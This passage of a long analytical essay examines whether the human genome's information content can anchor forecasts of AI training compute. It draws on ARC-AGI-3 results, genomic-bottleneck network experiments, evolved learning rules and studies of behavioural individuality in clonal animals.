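*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. The card can perform up to about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 400 million per second for each of the network's weights. Even at a tenth of that speed, CompressARC exceeds the ratio of computation to weights that the genome anchor requires, so a network with a ratio that high can do something useful.

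But CompressARC also supports Cotra's objection, because most of its knowledge is in an architecture that people designed by hand. Rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours rotates the network's output or swaps its colours in exactly the same way, and special operations help the network extend lines and shift objects. When Liao and Gu trained a standard image network on the same puzzles under the same restrictions, it solved 0.75%. CompressARC also doesn't fit the comparison of weights with a genome, because it discards its weights after every puzzle and keeps only the architecture. Its weights correspond to what an animal learns during its life, and its code to what the animal inherits.

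Researchers are still developing small recursive networks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions seven variants, most for puzzles. These networks weaken the argument that any useful compact architecture would have been in use by 2020. But the two to five years in Cotra's first interpretation ended in 2025, and nobody has announced a general-purpose model that performs close to 13 million operations per parameter per second.

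### The genome as a limit on long episodes

Cotra finds the other interpretation more convincing. A company could train a network with trillions of weights mostly on short tasks with immediate feedback, such as predicting the next word. Only a core of hard abilities, such as learning a complex new skill over several months, would need long training episodes. Everything evolution encoded about these abilities fits in the genome's 750 megabytes, so there may be relatively little to learn, and the number of long episodes needed may be closer to that for a network with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters than for one with trillions.

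She is still somewhat sceptical, because she thinks either interpretation would have led to better meta-learning results by 2020. Her test case is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. She calculates that training it in the ordinary way would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so it is no surprise that nobody had done it.

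If the genome sets the number of long episodes, it should be much cheaper. Mice have about as many base pairs as humans, so a mouse also corresponds to 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. With one hour-long data point per parameter, the cost is

$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} = 2.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

which Cotra gives as $2.25 million. (At her own price it is $2.7 million.) AlphaStar had cost around $1 million to train, so several companies could have afforded this. Since no model could learn a complex game in this way despite various attempts, she considers this substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

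The comparison between the two costs is flawed because Cotra changes two assumptions at once. The $200 million figure uses the formula $1{,}700 \times P^{0.8}$ for the number of data points, while the $2.25 million figure uses one data point per parameter. (Her printed formula for the larger figure has 10¹¹ parameters, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but her result matches 3 × 10⁹ parameters.) The table shows the cost for each combination of assumptions.

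| Data points needed | 3 × 10⁹ parameters | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 × P^0.8 | $230 million | $77 million |
| One per parameter | $11 million | $2.7 million |

Using the genome's figure reduces the cost only three- or fourfold. The rest of the hundredfold difference comes from changing the data rule. Cotra uses the first rule for the genome anchor elsewhere in her forecast, and under that rule the mouse-sized model costs $77 million, far more than AlphaStar. If a cost of $200 million explains why nobody had trained such a model, $77 million explains it almost as well, so the missing results were much weaker evidence against the anchor than she thought.

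Models that learn unfamiliar games now exist. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of visual games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and two private sets of 55. According to *VISTA* (2026), which also uses the public games, the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number first-time human players need. A model gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

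On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on one of the private sets. The test cost $26,000, or about $470 per game. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% in a different setup that uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context.

The setup matters because the model has to learn each game through its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Its score tripled without further training after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense old parts of the context when space ran out. GPT-5.6 also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. This is what one would expect if learning during use takes place in the memory while the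 weights stay fixed.

Part of the poor result in March may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from before the September results, cleared every level and no longer needed more actions than people did. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

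These results contradict the premise of the mouse argument, since models can now learn new games in few actions. They don't support the idea of a compact transformative model, because the models that did well are probably hundreds or thousands of times larger than 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. DeepSeek R1 has about 900 times that many, though OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra. A smaller network had some early success. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system in a July 2025 preview of the games used a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with reinforcement learning, and scored 12.58%. The preview used an earlier version of the test, so this score isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

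Nobody has tested the idea that the genome limits the number of long episodes, so it remains possible. One hour-long episode for each of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters comes to about 8 trillion tokens at Cotra's reading speed, roughly half as many as Llama 3 was trained on. The rule of $1{,}700 \times P^{0.8}$ episodes gives about 230 trillion tokens. To find out which figure is closer, one would need to know how many long episodes a model like GPT-6 Astra was trained on and how long they were.

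## Is the genome a compressed form of the brain's initial wiring?

If a network's weights correspond to synapses rather than to the bytes of the genome, the genome is more like a compressed file that expands into the starting weights. Many animals have useful synapses before they have any experience to learn from. The neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Alexei Koulakov of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory hold a similar view, and they and their colleagues have tried it out on artificial networks.

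### Skills at birth

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador starts from how little time animals have to learn. One system that answers questions about pictures needed over ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second would need nearly four months without sleep to match that, and most animals have far less time than a child. Colts walk a few hours after birth, squirrels leap between trees at a few months old, and spiders can hunt from the start. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

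Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that is already present at birth, not from clever learning. The plans for this wiring must be in the genome, which in humans is about 600,000 times too small for a list of connections and only has room for compact rules. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He also suggests that it may be an advantage, because a short set of rules has to be general. The human genome could have been larger, after all, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size. (A list would not fit there either. Forty human genomes still fall short by a factor of 15,000.)

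Shuvaev and colleagues use a small model to explain why natural selection would favour inborn skill. If $p(t)$ is the probability that an animal is still alive at time $t$, then

$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1 - s\,(1 - c(t))],$$

where $c(t)$ is the share of its decisions that are correct and $s$ sets how much mistakes matter. Animals that start with a high $c$ replace those that start from nothing within several dozen generations. The model charges nothing for inborn skill, however, and Shuvaev and colleagues admit that it doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. Zador expects learning to pay off where the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out for itself where the groves are.

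### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues model development with two kinds of network. The large one does the task. In their first experiment it is the digit network with 800 intermediate units, which has 636,010 parameters if one includes the biases, constants that the units add to their sums. A much smaller genomic network contains the wiring rules and never receives an image. The method works as follows:

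1. Every unit of the large network has a binary label of ten digits. For a pixel, five digits give the column and five the row, in a code where neighbouring positions differ in only one digit. The intermediate units carry serial numbers in binary, and each of the ten output units has a 1 in a different place.
2. To set a weight, the program feeds the labels of the two units it connects, 20 digits in all, into the genomic network. The output is a single number, the weight. Doing this for all 627,200 pairs of a pixel and an intermediate unit fills the first layer. Two more genomic networks produce the second layer and the biases of the intermediate units.
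3. The large network starts from these weights and trains on 10,000 images.
4. The genomic networks train on a sample of the resulting weights until their outputs come closer to them. They then generate a complete new set of weights, and the program returns to step 3.

Each of the 500 rounds stands for a generation, and the first starts from random weights. The final test uses the weights produced by the genomic networks, without further training. The labels stand for combinations of molecules on the surface of neurons, which help growing nerve fibres find their partners.

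The labels add almost nothing to the description, because a short program can generate them by counting. For the best digit network, the genomic networks and the few biases they don't generate come to 1,973 numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up about 8 kilobytes, while the generated weights take up 2.5 megabytes.

### What the large network can do before training

The table gives the accuracy on unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The large network for CIFAR-10 had nine convolutional layers. A network with random weights gets 10% right on either task.

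| Task | Large network | Genome | Compression | Accuracy at birth | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470× | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146× | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361× | 56% | 89% |

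The recovery is only approximate. Even with the largest genomes, the digit network makes about three times as many mistakes at birth as an ordinary trained network, and the CIFAR-10 network about twice as many. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its accuracy at birth fell to 10%, so the arrangement of the weights matters. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that a suitable spread of weight sizes helps learning by itself.

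Finding a small genome also took more training than finding good weights directly. The digit network trained on five million images over the 500 rounds, or about 83 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training took about 20 passes. For CIFAR-10, each round had ten full passes, for a total of 5,000.

Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to keep only generally useful features, which would help with new tasks. In their first test, however, a network that started with wiring for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Starting from the full set of generated weights worked as well as starting from a trained CIFAR-10 network, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer was carried over, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes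 through the data with generated weights, compared with 4.8 with directly copied weights. Generated weights also led to faster learning when the first two layers were carried over. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. The early layers seem to detect features that many images share, while the late layers seem to be specific to the original categories.

The method also worked for video games and simulated movement. In BeamRider, a genome 492 times smaller than the network preserved almost all of the network's performance, and scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. But training had only doubled the score, so there may not have been much skill to preserve. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose network has only 6,092 parameters, 4.9-fold compression gave nearly full performance from the first attempt.

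The compression factors are a poor guide to how well the method would work on a brain, because they depend on how oversized the large network is. If the digit network had 15,000 intermediate units instead of 800, it would have about 12 million weights. Its labels would be only four digits longer, so a genomic network of nearly the same size would compress it more than 5,000-fold, provided it still worked. Labels for 10¹¹ neurons need only 37 digits each. A genomic network that takes two such labels and otherwise keeps the layers of the largest digit version has about 2,600 parameters, or 10 kilobytes, and could assign a weight to every pair of neurons in a human brain. By comparison, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing only the connections that exist in the cortex would take 260 terabytes. The genome has ample room for rules of this type, but nobody knows whether any such rules would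 produce a working brain.

### Wiring rules from gene expression

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a model closer to biology. Each neuron expresses some of $G$ genes to varying degrees, and a table $O$ records how strongly a neuron with one gene connects to a neuron with another. The weights between two layers are

$$W = X_{\text{in}}\, O\, X_{\text{out}}^{T},$$

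where the rows of $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ list the gene expression of each neuron. Training adjusts $X$ and $O$, and the program recalculates the weights from them for every batch of images, so the weights themselves never learn anything.

In this basic form the model hardly compresses anything. Barabási and colleagues tried it on a digit-recognition network without intermediate units, which has 7,840 weights and reaches 93% accuracy after ordinary training. One gene gave about 25% accuracy. Five genes gave over 80%, with half as many parameters as the network has weights, and matching the full 93% took nine genes and 90% as many parameters. The model needs so many parameters because the table $X$ has an entry for every gene in every neuron. A human genome has less than a tenth of a bit for each neuron in the brain, so it can't contain such a table, and neurons have to get their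 identities from somewhere else.

In a second version, the genes a neuron expresses depend on its position. The neurons sit on a grid, and each gene has a centre from which its expression fades with distance. Three numbers describe each gene in each layer, however many neurons the layer has. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, an earlier version of the work, illustrate how this produces useful wiring. In their example, four genes, blue, red, green and yellow, are each most active in a different part of the input. A neuron that accepts connections only from cells with the blue gene receives signals from the top left corner. One that requires both blue and red receives them from the top centre, and one that accepts either blue or yellow responds to a diagonal. A few such rules cover the whole input with simple filters, much as a convolutional network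 does.

Using positions allows much greater compression. Barabási and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network with 784 intermediate units and about 622,000 weights. It classified more than 80% of digits correctly with roughly 0.025% as many parameters as weights, which corresponds to about ten genes. With less than 0.1% as many, accuracy rose above 90%.

A control experiment makes these figures less remarkable. Barabási and colleagues also generated the weights as $W = RP$, where $R$ is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only $P$. This is closely related to the description from a seed and 290 numbers that reached 90% on digits. For the network with intermediate units, this method needed about as few parameters as the gene model, though for the smaller network the gene model did better when there were very few parameters. Recognizing digits evidently takes little information,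 and several unrelated kinds of rule can supply it, so the gene model's success is weak evidence that brains use its kind of rule. The gene model has also predicted wiring rules for the electrical connections of the worm *C. elegans*. This is more direct evidence, but the worm's genome is large enough to hold a full list of its connections.

The gene model can also supply a good starting point for learning instead of a finished skill. In one experiment, the network had to tell apart five unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each and updating its weights twice. An ordinary network, first trained on other characters, got 89.5% right. A gene model with ten times fewer parameters got 90.5%, and a position-based one with 1,000 times fewer got 83.2%. The ordinary network's accuracy declined when this earlier training went on too long, but the gene models' did not.

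### Rules for connecting copied modules

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to recurrent networks on tasks that test memory. The network receives a string of zeros and ones, one digit per step. In the harder of two tasks, it must determine whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd number of ones, for every $n$ from 2 to a maximum $N$.

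The network grows with the task. A module of 20 to 80 units first learns the two-digit case. Once it exceeds 98% accuracy, the program copies the module, freezes its internal and input weights, and assigns the copy to the three-digit case, and so on. Only the connections from each module to the next still have to be found. In one version, ordinary training adjusts them directly. In the other, a small genomic network generates each connection from the positions of the sending and receiving units in their modules and the module's number.

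With direct training, the number of parameters grows with $N$ and with the square of the module size. For modules of 80 units and $N = 40$, the connections between modules alone come to about 240,000 weights. The genomic network has roughly 3,000 parameters, and this number hardly changes as modules are added. The connections it produced were very similar from one module to the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for direct training. The remaining small differences between modules seem to matter, because copying the connections exactly, as the method does with the rest of the module, had failed in earlier work. In modules of fewer than 60 units, the generated connections withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones.

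Hamidi and colleagues' experiment does not test skill at birth, because the first module learns its task through ordinary training and the output weights of every module still have to be trained. The genomic network also stores a learned list of numbers for each unit position. A genome could not do this for every neuron in a brain, but it could for a module that the brain repeats many times, and Zador mentions a long-standing conjecture that the cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit. The parity task suits such a design unusually well because it requires the same operation at every stage.

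### From artificial networks to brains

These experiments show that a few hundred or a few thousand numbers can regenerate some learned solutions well enough to be useful. Whether brains store solutions this way is a separate question, partly because the genomes in the experiments learn in a way that evolution doesn't. In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, the large network improves through experience and the genomic network then imitates the result, as though a parent's practice changed the genes it passed on. They call this Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, but think the net effect is similar to that of natural selection over hundreds of millions of years. Barabási and colleagues and Hamidi and colleagues also use gradients to train their wiring rules. Natural selection works only through survival, and under Silva's limit, the search by methods that learn from scores alone grows exponentially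 with the amount of structure not supplied in advance.

One earlier experiment avoids this problem. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used an evolutionary method to adjust the probabilities of connections between cell types. Their networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do, could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning. Inheriting connection probabilities is also more realistic than inheriting exact weights. Shuvaev and colleagues note that real developmental rules often involve chance, whereas their own genomic network always produces the same wiring.

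As with the seed and 290 numbers, the short description exists only for networks that training steered towards it. This matters little for the comparison with evolution, which doesn't need any particular wiring. But even if the genome is a compact description of a newborn's brain, we can't infer from that how compactly an adult's could be described.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation that connects a fly's measured wiring to a simulated body without adjusting anything. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. It reached only 18% in a control where each neuron had different partners but kept the same number of connections and their signs.

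Other functions depend less on the exact wiring. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), randomly rewired networks also produced the rhythm of leg movements, but the real wiring coordinated opposing muscles best. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in the fly larva, almost any network with the same coarse statistics as the real one has the same overall response, but the exact wiring determines where signals travel.

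A few numbers per cell type can specify the coarse statistics of the wiring, so inheriting a rhythm would take little genetic information. Routing signals from a smell to the right movement takes more information. The simulations use the wiring of animals that had already lived for some time, so they can't show whether that information came from genes or experience. Comparing individuals would help. Zador notes that in an inbred strain of *C. elegans*, the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm, as one would expect if most of it is inherited.

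### Stored skills or inborn drives?

A newborn animal might inherit a few drives and a fast way of learning instead of a circuit for each skill. A colt would then be born wanting to stand and move, and would learn to walk in its first hours. The HalfCheetah simulation gives a rough idea of whether there is time for this. With random starting weights, HalfCheetah needed about 3,000 attempts to learn to run, or about 42 hours if each attempt lasted the standard 50 simulated seconds. A colt has a more complicated body and less time, but the gap is small enough that a better learning method could close it.

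However, a drive doesn't specify how the animal should satisfy it. HalfCheetah rewards moving forward with little force, and networks that started from random weights often earned that reward by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Networks that started from a genome ran normally. Colts don't each invent their own way of moving, so they probably inherit more than a desire to move, although the shape of their legs and the pain of falling must also rule out many alternatives.

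The case for stored wiring is stronger in some examples than in others. A rat that fears the smell of a fox the first time it meets it can't have learned this, so it must have inherited a connection from certain smell receptors to the fear response. But such a connection is easy to store, since picking one receptor type out of about a thousand takes 10 bits. Web-building is far more elaborate, and storing a drive instead of the wiring wouldn't save much information. A spider that learned by trial and error would need an inborn standard for a good web, which the genome would also have to encode.

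The foster experiments with deer mice rule out teaching by the parents, but not learning by practice. A mouse might inherit a complete digging programme, or only a preference for tunnels of a certain length. Observing whether its first burrow already has the right form could distinguish the two. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, but have to learn which face belongs to whom. Young rats form a map of their surroundings on their first trip outside the nest, but its contents depend on the place. Zador describes these as cases in which inherited wiring provides a scaffold for learning.

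Experiments that block neural activity provide the clearest evidence that some circuits need no learning. Barabási and colleagues cite work on ferrets in which cells of the visual system came to prefer lines at a particular orientation before the animals opened their eyes, even when researchers silenced the spontaneous activity that could have served as practice. But these detectors are simple, repetitive structures, which compact rules produce most easily. Newborn skills are also weaker evidence of innate wiring in humans, who, as Zador says, spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

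One of Zador's examples of a short wiring rule is a training recipe rather than a compressed wiring diagram. The rule is to "find the network that plays Go as well as possible" given the rules of the game, which is AlphaZero's training recipe. Elsewhere in the essay, Zador writes that the genome does not directly encode optimization principles, but this kind of rule is an optimization principle. A small genome can also contain rules for changing synapses, as in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021). In that case, the wiring at birth needs to supply only what an animal can't learn in time.

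## Is the genome a training recipe?

Zador's rule for Go leaves almost everything to learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, takes a similar view of the whole human genome. He objected to the genome anchor because people learn during their lives. He could see the sense in the anchor if they didn't, since everything an adult brain can do would then have to come from the genome.

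### A lifetime as one training run

Byrnes compares a human life, about a billion seconds, to a complete training run. In Cotra's genome anchor, a life instead corresponds to a single episode within a run, so the other parts of the analogy also correspond to different things.

| Biology | Byrnes | Genome anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Architecture, learning rule and settings | Weights |
| One lifetime | One training run | One training episode |
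| An adult's synapses | Trained weights | Activations |
| Evolution over many lifetimes | Trying out different training setups | One training run |

A training run has few settings, called hyperparameters, and people adjust them between runs. The biggest projects are too expensive to run many times, so people test settings on smaller models, diagnose what went wrong and extrapolate. Byrnes believes OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once.

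His main reason for this mapping is that almost all the information in a trained model enters during training, and he thinks almost all the information in an adult brain enters during a lifetime. But matching parameters with synapses ignores instincts, and matching them with the genome ignores learning, so he expects the truth to lie between the two, much nearer to the synapses.

Whether experience supplies almost all the information depends on how much people know, which is hard to measure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, cite an estimate that people store about 1.5 megabytes when they acquire a language, a five-hundredth of the genome's 750 megabytes. They also mention that people recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects and may know megabytes about each. The total would be 30 gigabytes, or forty genomes, at one megabyte per category,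 but only 30 megabytes, or 4% of a genome, at one kilobyte per category.

How much information the genome holds for the brain is just as uncertain. Lillicrap and Kording note that the genome is highly redundant and mostly non-coding, and that most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably don't carry information for the brain, though nobody knows how much the non-coding parts contribute. If the brain's share is a few megabytes, experience supplies much more information, even at a kilobyte per category. Byrnes is probably right that experience supplies more, but the ratio could be anywhere from a few times to many thousands of times.

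### Rules that are simpler than their results

Lillicrap and Kording draw a similar analogy, but their concern is how well we can understand brains. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They conjecture that brains are similar, so the rules for development and learning may be far easier to understand than the connections those rules produce.

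Lillicrap and Kording begin their argument with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of priority never loses. No such list exists for Go. People have long tried to write one in instruction books, but any short set of rules leaves a great deal of room for improvement. Knowledge of the world is even harder to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts are neither innate nor derivable from a formula. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a working description of an adult brain that is short enough to understand is probably out of reach. One can only divide the subject into compact principles (anatomy and learning rules) and a mass of data. The papers on AlphaGo and on image classifiers already do this, since they give the architecture,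 cost function and learning rule in a few equations and merely point to the data.

Go and balloons are difficult in different ways, however. A Go network is hard to understand, but AlphaZero's code and the rules of the game are enough to rebuild one, while the facts about balloons are not in any code.

Lillicrap and Kording would like neuroscientists to put more effort into studying how the brain learns to work. They acknowledge that brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. A short description isn't necessarily readable, either. The genome, for example, has been available for years, but nobody can work out a learning rule from it.

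### What fits into a small genome

In two interviews from 2025, researchers discussed what the genome contains if it is too small to store the synapses. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born. He inferred that evolution has "some way of encoding the weights of our neural nets in ATCGs", the letters of DNA, though he had no idea how it works.

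Patel objected that the information for every synapse can't fit into three gigabytes of DNA (the correct figure is 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point). He thought evolution's role was closer to finding the algorithm for lifetime learning. Karpathy agreed that "obviously, the weights of the neural net are not stored in ATCGs". He now spoke of "miraculous compression", and of learning algorithms in the genome that take over some of the work. The two statements are compatible if the genome holds some wiring in compressed form and leaves the rest to learning, but neither specifies how much wiring the genome holds.

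Karpathy also called pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict internet text, "crappy evolution", because it provides a starting point for later learning. This comparison matches the weights to the genome, as the genome anchor does. Patel replied that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pre-training supplies both, and that the knowledge may be holding the models back.

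Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, gave Patel a more detailed answer in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. His hunch is that evolution put much of its complexity into cost functions, which differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. He compared them to "a lot of Python code". Patel remarked that a reward function in Python is one line, so a thousand of them wouldn't take up much space. A thousand lines of 80 characters fill 80 kilobytes, about a nine-thousandth of the genome.

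Marblestone was drawing on a later theory of Byrnes's. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as a division of the brain into two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out much like a network with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and reward signals. Marblestone explained with a spider how a short inherited rule can have wide effects:

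1. A simple inborn visual system detects something small, dark and fast moving towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
2. Another part of the brain, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment ahead. Its inputs are whatever concepts the cortex has learned so far.
3. If the cortex has learned the word "spider", the word helps to predict the flinch. A remark that there is a spider on your back can then cause alarm.

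The inherited rule refers to size, darkness and speed, and learning extends it to a word that evolution never encountered.

As evidence, Marblestone cited surveys of cell types, especially in the mouse brain. The steering regions seem to have many more specialized types than the cortex. He would expect this if the genome wires inborn circuits individually, because two neurons can only find each other without learning if they carry distinctive molecules. The cortex repeats a pattern, which takes little extra code, just as the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do, and Marblestone said that nobody knows how they are all connected. When Patel asked how much of the genome goes into this wiring, he had no figure. The comparison with single lines of Python also understates how much the genome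 has to specify, because a line that calls a spider detector is short only if the detector already exists, and the genome has to build that too.

### Learning rules evolved in mazes

*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* put the idea of an inherited learning rule to a direct test. The team, mainly from the Chinese company Baidu, evolved networks whose connections start out random in every life and change while the network acts. After each step, a connection from a unit with activity $x$ to a unit with activity $y$ changes by

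$$\Delta w = m\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D).$$

The signal $m$, shared by a whole layer, scales the changes up or down, much as dopamine is thought to do in brains. The numbers $A$ to $D$ are inherited. If each connection has its own four, the genome needs four times as many numbers as the network has connections. The team therefore made each coefficient a product of two numbers, one for the sending unit and one for the receiving unit. For $n_x$ senders and $n_y$ receivers, this takes $4(n_x + n_y)$ numbers instead of $4 n_x n_y$.

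The network had 15 inputs, 64 recurrent units and five outputs. During its life, 5,120 numbers changed, made up of 64 × 64 + 64 × 15 = 5,056 connections and 64 activations. It inherited 1,347 numbers, of which 828 were for the learning rules, 130 for the dopamine-like signals and 389 for parts that stayed fixed.

Each life consisted of eight attempts to find the goal in the same unfamiliar maze, with at most 200 steps per attempt. The agent could see only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Each generation had 360 genomes, each tested on 12 mazes, and evolution ran for at least 15,000 generations, or about 65 million lives. The first two attempts didn't count towards a genome's score, so a network could explore during them without lowering its score. The team then tested the best genomes on 2,048 new mazes of each size.

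| Network | Inherited numbers | Adaptive numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short learning rules | 1,347 | 5,120 | Among the best in all mazes |
| Separate rule for every connection | 20,743 | 5,120 | No better than the short rules |
| Fixed weights with memory (LSTM) | 20,805 | 128 | Slightly ahead in 9 × 9 mazes, behind in 15 × 15 and 21 × 21 |
| Short learning rules, 32 units | 707 | 1,536 | Much worse than with 64 units |

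The network with fixed weights started well but stopped improving around the third attempt. The one with short rules started badly, because its connections were random, but it kept improving, and in the largest mazes it was still improving at the end of its life. Its connections drifted steadily in a direction that depended on the maze, while its activations fluctuated from step to step. The team suggests that connections can hold long-term memories that would interfere with short-term ones if activations had to store both. This would explain why the network with short rules had an advantage only in larger mazes, where lives are longer.

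A separate rule for every connection can do anything the short rules can, so it must have failed to do better because of the search. The team suspects that a larger set of inherited numbers is harder to evolve, or fits the training mazes too closely. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome can be an advantage.

The experiment is a weaker test of Byrnes's claim that experience supplies most of the information. If every cell is either wall or passage, a 21 × 21 maze takes at most 441 bits to describe, plus a few for the start and the goal. The inherited numbers take about 43,000 bits at 32 bits each. Even if 8 bits each were enough, these networks would inherit far more information than they could learn about a maze.

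These rules also can't scale to a whole brain in their current form, because eight numbers per neuron wouldn't fit in the human genome. If all neurons of a type shared their eight numbers, 5,000 types would take only 160 kilobytes, but sharing may hurt performance. When the team merged 20,224 separate rules into 1,144 by grouping similar ones, the network did worse in the two smaller mazes than it had with the short rules. The team expects a useful real-world system might need millions of inherited numbers and hundreds of millions of adaptive ones.

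### Experience as data and noise as the seed

If the genome is the code of a training recipe, the other ingredients should have counterparts too. Write $B$ for one particular adult brain, $G$ for the genome, $E$ for a record of the person's experience and $N$ for a record of the chance events during development. Then

$$K(B \mid \text{cell}) \le |G| + |E| + |N| + c,$$

where the fertilized egg, the surrounding conditions and the laws of physics come free of charge.

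Experience fits the role of the data well, except that a language model's training text is the same whatever the model does, while what a child sees depends on where the child crawls. AlphaZero's games also depend on its own play. The record $E$ needs to include only what the outside world contributed, since the rest follows from the state of the brain. Much of $E$ is also common to all children, including gravity, daylight, faces and voices. A description of what human brains have in common can take these for granted, just as Meta can with its training text when it describes a model.

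The counterpart of the random seed would be whatever makes two animals differ when their genes and surroundings are the same. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* calls such differences stochastic individuality and gives the example of identical twins who grow up in the same environment. It suggests a model that works almost exactly like a seed, in which each animal's brain makes its own random draw from a shared distribution.

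Human twins never have identical experiences, so clones raised apart give better evidence. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, studied the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning and needs no parental care. They moved 26 genetically identical fish into identical separate tanks right after birth and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Fish that started out faster still tended to be faster ten weeks later, and the differences gradually widened. Neither body size nor the mother's identity explained these differences.

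An earlier experiment, *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, found that individual differences accounted for about 30% of the variation in behaviour, and that first keeping the young fish with others for up to 28 days didn't change this. These differences could have causes other than chance. Laskowski and colleagues list differences in the mothers' hormones or resources, chemical marks on the DNA, and events in the hours before the fish reached their tanks.

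Work on fruit flies traces such differences to the wiring. *What makes each of us unique?* describes a study by Linneweber and colleagues of a group of visual neurons whose number varied from 22 to 68. Each neuron grows at random into one of two target areas. The degree of left-right asymmetry in the wiring of one area determined how a fly performed when orienting towards objects. Performance was stable over a fly's life, and its offspring didn't inherit it. The cause of the randomness remains unclear. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, which found substantial differences in smell preferences among genetically identical flies, considers possible causes ranging from the jostling of molecules to the exact amount of food in the vial.

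Like a seed, this noise settles details the recipe leaves open, but it may take far more bits to describe, since nobody knows of a short program that would reproduce the molecular accidents in an embryo. These accidents resemble starting weights drawn from real coin tosses, together with timing differences between chips at every later step. An exact description of one person's brain may therefore have to include an enormous $N$, however short the genome is, though almost any $N$ will give a brain that works as well as a typical human one.

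### The cell as the machine that runs the code

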